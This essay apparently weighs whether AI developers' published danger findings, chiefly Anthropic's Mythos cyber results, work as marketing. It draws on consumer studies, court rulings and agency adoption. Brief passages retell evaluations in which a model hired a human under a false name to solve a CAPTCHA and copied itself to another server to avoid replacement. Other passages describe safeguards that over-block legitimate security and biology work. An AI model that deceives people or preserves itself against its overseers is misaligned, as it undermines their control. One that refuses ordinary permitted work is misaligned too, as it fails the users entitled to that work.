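Kramer, Irmak and colleagues (2012) tested the first premise more directly in *The effect of a no-pain, no-gain lay theory on product efficacy perceptions*. They showed 150 students an ad for Buckley's cough syrup that described the taste as either great or awful. Students who enjoy thinking hard, according to a standard questionnaire, rated the syrup about 1.7 points more effective on a seven-point scale when the ad called its taste awful. The described taste made no difference to the ratings of students who dislike thinking hard.

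In a second experiment, 106 students read about an invented allergy medicine whose side effects, vomiting and severe stomach cramps, were either common or rare. The roughly 30 percent who took allergy medicine themselves rated the version with common side effects more effective (5.23 versus 4.39). The other students saw no difference. The gap between users and non-users fell just short of statistical significance, so this result is weaker than the first.

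The readers who mistook danger for quality here were the thoughtful and the involved. Kramer and colleagues suggest that these readers assume nobody would keep buying a medicine that makes them suffer unless it worked. In a third experiment, with a painkiller, the effect appeared only when the product had been on sale for a relatively long time. A frontier model released last week has no such record, so this reasoning gives readers little basis for thinking it is good.

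Research on illegal products offers a parallel to restricted release. *Consumers Believe Legal Products Are Less Effective Than Illegal Products* (Gershon, Lieberman and Scott, 2025) found in eight experiments that people think a weight-loss drug, tooth whitener or painkiller works better if it is illegal, even when everyone sees the same before-and-after photographs. Participants apparently reasoned that governments restrict access to strong products, and that strong products have larger effects, both good and bad.

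In signaling theory, withholding a model is poor evidence of its strength, but these experiments suggest that many people would take it as evidence anyway. However, a government gains nothing when people think a drug it bans is strong, while a developer may gain a great deal when people think the model it restricts is strong. A suspicious buyer would notice that difference. The effect also disappeared when Gershon and colleagues told participants that the legal and illegal products were equally strong. Similarly, a security team that has read the UK AI Security Institute's test results for Mythos Preview has less reason to guess the model's strength from its access rules.

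Another experiment, described in UCLA Anderson Review, compared two messages meant to discourage people from taking Adderall, a stimulant for attention deficit disorder, as a study aid. Telling people that the drug doesn't help those without the disorder reduced their interest, but a message about safety did not. If AI customers respond similarly, calling a model dangerous may hurt its sales less than showing that cheaper models can find the same software flaws.

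Evidence from people who had actually taken a drug points the other way. *Mechanisms of Perceived Treatment Assignment and Subsequent Expectancy Effects* reanalyzed a trial in which depressed patients received one of two active treatments or a placebo without knowing which. Patients often changed their guess about what they were taking, and did so when their symptoms improved. Side effects did not seem to influence their guesses, but patients on the placebo reported about as many as the others, so side effects were a poor clue in this trial. Still, the finding suggests that buyers may rely less on signs of danger once they can see results for themselves.

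### When a list of dangers makes each one look smaller

Quanta Magazine's essay on scary AI stories likens system cards to the side-effect list in a drug commercial. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, studied how such lists affect listeners. They played a real commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta to 804 Americans. Half heard the full 78-second version, and half heard a version three seconds shorter that left out three minor side effects. People who heard the full version thought the side effects were less severe overall than those who heard the shorter one, although they remembered more of the serious ones.

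This happens because people average the side effects instead of adding them up. If a stroke counts as 9 out of 10 for severity and a dry mouth as 1, a listener who averages rates a drug that causes both at 5 and a drug that causes only strokes at 9. Sivanathan and Kakkar found the same pattern in print ads and in a table of facts about a drug. The effect was fairly small, at about 0.29 standard deviations across their studies, and it disappeared when they printed the serious side effects in large, bold red type.

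The longer list made the drugs more attractive only indirectly. People who thought the side effects were milder liked the drug more, but the list had no significant direct effect on its appeal. The experiments also never compared ads with and without a warning.

A 200-page system card that reports a biological weapons finding alongside many small lapses could have a similar effect on anyone who reads it through. That would reduce the warning's harm to the developer, which bears on the third premise, but it would not make the model look more powerful. Most people hear only the worst finding, from a headline or an executive summary, so they have no milder findings to average it with.

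### Why business software may differ

A model's working exploits mainly threaten people other than its buyer, whereas a medicine's side effects fall on the person who buys it. A security team that wants the dangerous skill itself can find such a model attractive without the folk belief that gain requires pain.

Businesses can also try software before they commit to it. Kramer and colleagues point out that patients often can't tell whether a medicine worked even after taking it, so they judge it by its taste or side effects. A company can usually see within weeks whether a coding assistant saves its programmers time. Security products are as hard to judge as medicine, so a frightening reputation could influence their buyers more.

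Several people usually have to approve a large software contract, and one refusal can stop it. A finding that attracts the security team may alarm the lawyers. An experiment on individuals who spend a few dollars can't show which reaction would decide the purchase.

### Experiments with warnings about AI

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 Americans for their views on AI before and after reading texts about it. Describing AI in human terms, for example as thinking or deciding, made little or no difference to those views. The study came close to testing the first premise, though that was not its purpose.

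To check that one reading session could change anyone's mind, they also gave 97 of these people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks, including one that compared AI's future power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they hadn't. The readers also had less confidence in safety testing, but part of that change may be because the researchers asked different questions about it before and after.

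The packet did not seem to make AI look more useful. Hou and colleagues asked participants whether AI would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, whether people would prefer it to them, and whether it would replace human experts and human contact. For these answers combined, the data were seven times more likely if the packet had no effect than if it had one. Results for most of the individual questions were inconclusive, so the packet may have had a small effect on some of them.

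This counts against the idea that any frightening text about AI impresses the general public. It is weaker evidence about the effect of dangerous capability findings, because the packet was about AI in general. Participants did not read that a particular model had written 181 exploits, and probably few of them were choosing software for a bank.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three larger experiments, conducted in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. In two of the experiments, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25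 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the rise was 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, which could have been due to chance after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests they had run.

Reading about catastrophe made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause one, but they could believe that without thinking AI is good at useful work. The question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. Hoes and Gilardi recognized that some people may therefore have been rating probability rather than ability. In their second experiment, they asked how powerful people thought AI was, which would have been more relevant to the first premise, but the article reports only on capability, likelihood and impact.

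The experiments provide some evidence against the charge, often made alongside the criti-hype argument, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. People who had read about existential risk worried about immediate harms roughly as much as everyone else. The experiments did not cover newsrooms or legislatures, where attention could still shift.

Warnings that a model is unreliable have a more predictable effect. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, studied 500 people who read about using chatbots for health questions. Some saw only a generic disclaimer, while others read a series of cards about specific risks. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and cards specifically about health lowered it further. They also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions. People still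 preferred chatbots for emotional companionship, whatever they had read.

A field study, *Safety Nudges* (2026), added risk notices to people's everyday use of chatbots. Participants reported that the answers were less consistently correct with the notices than in the month before, but their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed. The study had no comparison group, so the notices may not have caused all of the change. If they did, people can become more careful about individual answers without changing their opinion of the product.

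These results support the earlier judgment that findings of AI misbehavior are poor advertising. But none of the AI experiments asked people what they would pay for a model, or told different groups different things about how dangerous the same model was. The first two premises of the criti-hype argument therefore rest on analogies with medicines and on the practical uses of cyber skills, rather than on direct evidence that danger warnings make customers buy AI.

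### What customer behavior could show

Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring of 2026 can't show whether the Mythos warning brought in customers, because the total covers every Claude product. Revenue after September would be even harder to interpret, because Jacob Coxon's warning covered OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

Requests for access to Mythos Preview would be more direct evidence of whether the warning attracted customers, though a company might apply because it feared attackers with similar tools or because a competitor already had the model. The best evidence would come from companies that asked for Mythos, did not get it, and then bought another Claude model or went elsewhere. If Anthropic's sales records showed that many of them bought a Claude model they had not been planning to buy, the warning would have worked as advertising for products that carried no such warning.

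### How the press retells danger findings

The story of GPT-4 hiring a person to solve a CAPTCHA puzzle shows how much detail can be lost before a finding reaches the public. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told it on the talk show *Morning Joe*, where one of the hosts called it terrifying. He also told it on *The Daily Show* and in The New York Times. Quanta Magazine read the transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which had run the test. Researchers had instructed the model to hire a person on the website TaskRabbit and had given it an account, a false name and a credit card. When the model lost track of the task, they reminded it that it couldn't solve the puzzles but the worker could.

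Harari's story closely matched the account in OpenAI's system card. A reporter who checked it against the card would have found it accurate, and only the transcripts would have given a different impression.

The essay's other example is a 2025 talk in London, where Geoffrey Hinton said that a chatbot had copied itself to another server after learning that researchers planned to replace it. Transcripts from the testing organization Apollo Research show that the researchers had ordered the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost". They then gave it a company email that explained the coming shutdown and how the model could copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4.

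A critic chose these two examples, so they don't show how often coverage of danger findings leaves out such details. Skepticism about Mythos Preview appeared in the press much sooner. Within five days of the announcement, The Guardian and The Observer had both carried Heidy Khlaaf's objections, and reporters could soon cite firmer evidence from the UK institute's tests. But most of the outside experts could not try the model, so quoting them did not necessarily provide an outside check.

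Quanta's essay also considers what such stories imply for customers. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo told the magazine that a truly autonomous robot would probably refuse to go to Mars because the trip was too risky. A model that cared about its own survival would be a worse worker than one that didn't, so the stories can promote a product only if the audience admires the model's cunning and doesn't think about its disobedience.

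### Public opinion

Serazio calls AI a deeply unpopular technology, citing a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026. The survey came out between the Mythos announcement and Coxon's resignation, but one poll can't show whether warnings caused the dislike. People also use products they distrust. Zhou and colleagues cite a tracking poll in which 32 percent of American adults had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude for health information or advice in the past year.

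Extinction does not seem to be the public's main worry. People in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern than warnings about extinction, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and can't connect the end of humanity with their daily lives. They want to mobilize the public behind AI regulation, so they had a practical reason to find out which warnings work.

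If extinction warnings affect the public so little, they probably don't sell many chatbot subscriptions, but they may also hurt a company's consumer business less than one would expect from their content.

### A commercial with gravestones

In July 2026 Anthropic ran a commercial about the dangers of AI during the World Cup quarterfinal between Argentina and Switzerland. Landymore (2026) describes it in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. The commercial opens with a burning house. A voice asks whether AI can be trusted, over what looks like surveillance footage of a crowd. Another asks who will "hit the brakes if we need to", and the picture cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The tagline is "There's hope in hard questions."

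Anthropic's World Cup commercial was a departure from the more than seventy AI commercials in Serazio's study, which mostly promised efficiency and empowerment. It also leaves less doubt than usual about intent, because Anthropic bought time during a match to show these images under its own name and evidently expected to benefit.

Anthropic probably hoped to gain a reputation for responsibility. The images Landymore describes are about AI in general and wouldn't help a viewer decide whether Claude is better than ChatGPT. Anthropic's announcement said that people have many hard questions about AI and that "It's our job to address them." Landymore thinks the company wanted to convince viewers that it is the good guy of the industry. This is close to Richard Seymour's version of the argument, in which warnings promote a company as the right owner of a dangerous technology. A company might also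 present itself this way if it had found that viewers were already afraid and wanted to reassure them.

The ad is therefore good evidence that Anthropic saw some commercial value in acknowledging danger. The fourth premise is about how developers choose which dangers to test for and which results to publish. The ad is much weaker evidence for that, because a marketing department can use fears about AI without having any influence over the people who count exploits.

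Many early reactions were negative. One widely shared post mocked the commercial for raising the question of superintelligence by showing 300 gravestones for half a second. Sam Altman wrote that he had thought the commercial was satire, but he runs Anthropic's main competitor, and people who post about AI companies are a small and unusual part of a World Cup audience. If Steinhart and colleagues are right about delay, a survey on the night of the match could have given a different result from one two weeks later, when viewers might have forgotten the cemetery but remembered that the company seemed honest.

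## Danger findings and defense and intelligence buyers

A bank that buys a model skilled at breaking into software wants to repair its own systems. An intelligence agency may also want to break into other people's systems, so the dangerous skill can be what it is buying.

Governments also have less need to take a developer's word for what a model can do. In Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how the Pentagon checks Claude in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Before each new model goes into service, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host it run their own tests, with prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests and can't see the Pentagon's prompts. A buyer with this much access has little reason to infer a model's strength from a warning.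 But governments rarely publish such results, so outsiders have to judge this market largely from court papers and anonymous officials.

### Business that came before Mythos

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the District Court, Anthropic has supplied them with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025. Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. This agreement, the best-documented purchase in this market, came nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

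Claude Gov restricts users less than the public version does. The public version's safeguards can intervene, whereas Claude Gov's monitor only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores. By January 2026, the usage policy for Pentagon work also permitted offensive cyber operations, before Anthropic had announced a model that was exceptionally good at them.

### The dispute over limits on use

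In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon was planning to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. This was a statement against interest, because he was telling a military customer that the product wasn't good enough for a job the customer might want done. A company trying to sell through fear would have had reason not to admit this. On surveillance, however, he argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible", which makes the technology sound powerful.

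Neither argument was a dangerous capability finding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces a court order that names Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for what followed. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as a hazard and the other treats it as essential.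 Unlike a bank, the Defense Department can punish a supplier or compel it to deliver.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. He made the supply-chain designation formal on March 3.

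Civilian agencies complied quickly. The Treasury and the State Department stopped using Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic told a court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, justified the designation in a four-page memo. He complained, among other things, that Anthropic had used the negotiations for its own public relations. This resembles the criti-hype charge, though it came from a customer rather than a critic. But any publicity would have had to be very valuable to offset losses on that scale, and Hegseth had also aired his side in public. On March 4, two days after the date on his memo, Michael wrote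 to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### Mythos Preview in Washington

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 39 days after Trump's order. The District Court found that the company had briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside use the model, and that it later gave government partners access. On April 17 Amodei discussed Mythos with White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Both sides called the meeting productive.

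The briefings are weak evidence of motive, because a company that has found serious flaws in every major operating system ought to tell the government whether or not it hopes for a contract. But in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), an unnamed administration official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and said it was successfully using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government".

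This is unusually direct testimony that a danger warning impressed a buyer, though the official seems to have disliked the company. The official could observe that agencies were listening but was guessing about what Anthropic intended. The official also said the government has a responsibility to evaluate every model to know how far the technology has advanced. On that account, officials would have examined Mythos regardless of how Anthropic described it.

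Another official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic, and said the appeal was defensive. The Department of Energy worries about Chinese attacks on the power grid, so it wants tools that find weaknesses first. The warning may have helped by connecting Anthropic's product to a danger that officials already took seriously before Mythos.

Several agencies asked the Office of Management and Budget whether they could use Mythos. This is the best sign that publicity created demand, because the agencies had been told in February to drop Anthropic and were now asking about its newest model. But a California judge had since halted the wider blacklisting, as IBTimes UK's *The Pentagon Signs 7 Tech Giants for Classified AI Deployment* recounts, and by mid-April Anthropic could sell to agencies outside the Pentagon while its case continued. So some agencies might have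 come back even for an ordinary new Claude model.

### What agencies did with the model

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, is part of the Defense Department. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 19 that the agency was using Mythos Preview anyway, according to two unnamed sources. One of them said its use was spreading within the department. Anthropic and the Defense Department declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

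Firmer evidence came in June, when Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that General Joshua Rudd, who runs the NSA, had reported that Mythos got into nearly all of "our classified systems" within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) describes the wave of online speculation that followed and a correction from a US official. The official told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was red-teaming, in which authorized testers attack a network to find its weaknesses. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the findings to a red-team test, not an outside breach.

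The correction makes the feat less alarming, but it also supports the claim that government testers had tried Mythos on classified networks and found flaws. Outsiders still don't know how much access the testers gave the model to begin with, and the result could be remarkable or easy depending on that access. Warner's first version was excellent publicity for Anthropic, and it came from a senator who had no product to sell.

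The Five Eyes intelligence services (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned the same month that frontier AI could change cyber threats within months by helping both attackers and defenders move faster. They have no model to advertise, so their warning somewhat supports the substance of Anthropic's. But it isn't wholly independent, because some of these governments had learned about such models partly by using Anthropic's.

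#### Offensive use and the reported NSA contract

Press reports also describe possible offensive use, which would most distinguish the NSA from a buyer such as a bank. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* relays a Financial Times report that the NSA first tried Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then began exploring offensive operations. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) adds that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. If these accounts are right, the NSA wanted the same ability that Anthropic gave as its reason for not putting the model on general sale. The agency has said much less in public, and exploring offensive use does not mean relying on it.

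The evidence of a purchase is weaker. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, The New York Times reported that Wiles had personally approved continuing to supply Claude to the NSA and that a contract was being finalized. The contract would bar the model from processing Americans' data and leave out the "any lawful use" language. This would give Anthropic much of the protection against surveillance that it had failed to get from Hegseth.

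The same report gives a reason for the deal unrelated to danger. Intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others on their classified networks, but Mythos also ran on older chips. An agency whose older chips could run only one strong model would have reason to choose it even without a frightening announcement.

#### Slow adoption by civilian agencies

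The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, had an obvious use for Mythos. But it didn't get full access to Mythos Preview until about the second week of June, two months after the announcement, according to unnamed sources in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Technology leaders at other agencies still had no clear direction from the White House on how to obtain or install the model, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). By July, CISA was scanning government code for flaws, according to unnamed sources in *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos* (The News International, 2026).

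Agencies could also lose access to the model at short notice. After the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5, two people told Defense One. Later that month the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected organizations, according to *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026).

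Anthropic may have earned nothing from much of this use. The company told the District Court that it had committed substantial resources to securing critical software "at no cost to national security customers". Free access can lead to paid contracts later, as it can with companies, but the number of agencies trying Mythos doesn't measure sales.

### Why biology findings are harder to sell to governments

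The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and later joined the treaty that bans them. An official who reads that a model could help someone make a pathogen therefore can't lawfully buy it to make a weapon. The legitimate uses are defensive, such as developing vaccines, detecting outbreaks and working out what an enemy could do. To work out what an enemy could do, a government may need only to test the model, without becoming a regular customer.

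The safeguards that accompany a biology finding can also annoy the most suitable buyers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. A disease agency is bound to ask about pathogens, so biology safeguards are likely to hinder it. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the District Court saw no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. But government lawyers repeatedly brought up the episode in their case against the company.

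The officials who spoke to Axios in April were interested in hacking, and Axios reported that civilian agencies wanted to protect the power grid and the financial system. One would expect this if governments are interested in cyber findings as buyers, but in biology findings mainly as regulators and planners.

### The August and September rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Congress created the first in 2010 to keep sabotaged equipment out of sensitive military systems. On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had misused that law, had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. Lin noted that Anthropic can't reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. The government had also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin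 left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

She also treated the government's interest in Mythos as evidence in Anthropic's favor. She reasoned that officials who truly believed the company might sabotage its software would not be discussing sensitive projects with it.

The second case concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchases and went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On April 8, the day after the Mythos announcement, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI during an active conflict.

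On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the department's treatment of Claude as a national security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to block work the Pentagon considered authorized, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Lin had found no real basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its model, but Katsas gave more weight to the open disagreement about what Claude should do. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation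 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief on the government's side, makes the Pentagon's strongest argument, which doesn't depend on sabotage. The institute holds that a supplier can criticize the government or decline its business, but can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". That is a serious reason for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors from using Claude for unrelated work, as Hegseth had tried to do.

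The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work, while Lin's ruling against the other designation remains in effect. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The company argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November.

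### Government business or only attention

At the Pentagon, reports of Claude's power did not outweigh the political conflict. Hegseth cut Anthropic off even though he already thought highly of Claude. A Defense official told Axios that the February talks had lasted as long as they did only because "these guys are that good". The department had by then used Claude for well over a year, and Mythos had not yet been announced. After the announcement, the Pentagon kept defending the designation in court.

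On May 1 the Pentagon also announced agreements to use AI from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle on its classified networks. Privacy Guides Community's *Pentagon strikes deals with 8 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (2026), which reposts a CNN report, lists these eight companies, but IBTimes UK counted seven. Anthropic was left out, although it had published the best-known danger finding of the year. Nvidia and Oracle, known for chips and databases rather than warnings about their models, were included. A famous danger finding was neither necessary nor sufficient to win a Pentagon agreement, and acceptable contract terms mattered more.

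Outside the Pentagon, attitudes changed within weeks of the Mythos announcement. The White House negotiated with a company that the president had promised never to deal with again, and the NSA apparently used the company's model despite the designation. Mythos seems to have been an important reason for the change, though the California court's intervention and the shortage of new chips also helped. But the administration's decisions are an unreliable guide to what it valued. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (Sanger, Volz and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach to AI based more on whim and influence than on clear principles.

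There is good evidence that the Mythos finding drew attention to Anthropic in Washington, and reasonable evidence that it led agencies to try the model. The evidence that it led to paid business is much weaker. The largest agreement on record came before Mythos, some of the later access was free, and the one new contract the press described has another plausible explanation.

Even where Mythos did win a customer, the public warning may have had little influence on the sale. Anthropic briefed officials privately before April 7, and the NSA could test the model for itself. The warning probably mattered more to civilian agencies that had not tried Mythos and were asking for permission to use it. If the NSA contract becomes public, a high price for cyber work would suggest that the agency was paying for the model's dangerous skill, whereas a general license for Claude would look more like the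 business Anthropic already had in 2025.

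## What danger findings have cost developers

The third premise of the criti-hype argument is that developers gain more from danger warnings than they lose. No developer has published an account of such losses, but Anthropic had several kinds of loss in 2026. It kept a finished model off general sale, blocked some of its customers' legitimate work, and had to switch off its two best products for more than two weeks.

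The cause of a loss matters as well as its size. If a government restricts a model because of what the model can do, the developer might have lost just as much even if it had kept quiet about the danger. Other losses come from publishing the finding or from voluntary precautions.

### Nine weeks without general sales of Mythos

Anthropic listed prices for Mythos Preview on April 7, but most customers could not buy a model of that class until June 9, when the company released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards. It released Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners the same day.

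Anthropic has not said how much revenue it gave up in those nine weeks, but a rough estimate is possible. According to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, the company's annualized revenue had reached $19 billion after the first two months of the year. By late May it was about $47 billion. If it averaged $35 billion between April 7 and June 9, Anthropic took in about $6 billion in that period. If general sales of Mythos would have added 5 percent, the restriction cost about $300 million. The true figure could be much lower, since some customers would have bought Mythos instead of another Claude model.

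#### Whether Anthropic could have served more customers

The loss would also be smaller if Anthropic lacked the computing power to run Mythos for everyone who wanted it. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that skeptics suspected this, and that the suspicion had grown as Claude became less reliable. Anthropic said safety was its only motive.

The draft blog post that leaked in March is good evidence for the skeptics' view. In it, Anthropic called Mythos "very expensive" to serve and wrote that it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release," as The Information reported. The company wrote this unflattering admission about a new product before it announced the restriction. Anthropic was also already short of servers for its existing customers.

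Prices in June fit the same explanation. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives Fable 5's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two-fifths of Anthropic's list price for Mythos Preview. Anthropic could have afforded that cut if it had made the model cheaper to run, though it might also have cut the price to win customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* adds that subscribers got the model at no extra cost only until June 22. After that they needed usage credits, which suggests that heavy use was still expensive for Anthropic.

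But a shortage of computing power cannot fully explain the June launch. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and should cost about the same to run, yet Anthropic sold Fable to the public and kept Mythos for a small group of partners. A seller short of capacity can also raise the price until demand falls, without checking who the buyers are or limiting them to defensive security work.

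In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model then because it felt more confident in those safeguards.

In April, Anthropic probably had neither adequate safeguards nor enough servers for a general release, so the danger finding probably cost it less than the full nine weeks of sales. If the server shortage alone would have kept Mythos off the market for six of those weeks, the finding accounts for only three weeks of lost sales, or about $100 million in the example above.

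Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, so it chose to take the loss, whatever its size. A rival with an equally strong model and no published finding could have started selling it at once. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came fairly close to Mythos Preview on outside tests, was publicly available that spring.

### Safeguards that blocked legitimate work

When Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public, it set its cyber classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. With this "safety margin", someone who finds a way past the classifiers may get answers only to the harmless requests in the margin, not to dangerous ones. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and expected customers to find it frustrating.

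In *AI Waves 13*, robotwave reports that Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, found that the model refused anything loosely related to cybersecurity, even reading a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that a request for secure code counted as cyber work and sent the user to a weaker model. The classifiers also screened files and search results, so they could block a request because of text the user hadn't typed.

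Anthropic's most famous finding, which security specialists read about in April, was that a Claude model could find flaws in every major operating system. These specialists were the natural customers for such a model, but the version they paid for in June had safeguards that stopped it from reading a blog post on the subject. If the warning persuaded some of them to buy, the safeguards must have disappointed many of those buyers.

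#### Biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company's tests had shown that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it is often hard to tell such a person from a legitimate researcher. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

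The block affected people who wanted help understanding symptoms or lab results. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's tests. The classifier still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic conceded that this left the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development, an industry of potential customers that it says it particularly wants to serve. The company has since introduced a program that gives verified life scientists looser safeguards.

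Anthropic said the alternative to blocking nearly all biology was to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months until the classifiers were more precise. Blocking cost the company less than a delay would have, because programmers and other customers could start paying in June.

#### Lower scores on independent tests

The safeguards also lowered Fable 5's scores on tests that buyers use to compare models. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 percent to 55.56 percent, moving it from second place to 94th.

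On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.6 percent of the tasks that the safeguards diverted to it. The combined rate was 22.0 percent, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15 percent of the tasks if the combined rate is a simple weighted average. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0 percent overall, higher than Fable 5 with or without the diverted tasks.

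These results complicate the idea that danger warnings advertise a model's strength. A buyer who looked at such scores would see a weaker product than the danger findings described. But some scores suffered less than others. Even with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions, Fable 5 came first on a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, four points ahead of Opus 4.8.

#### Reduced performance without notice

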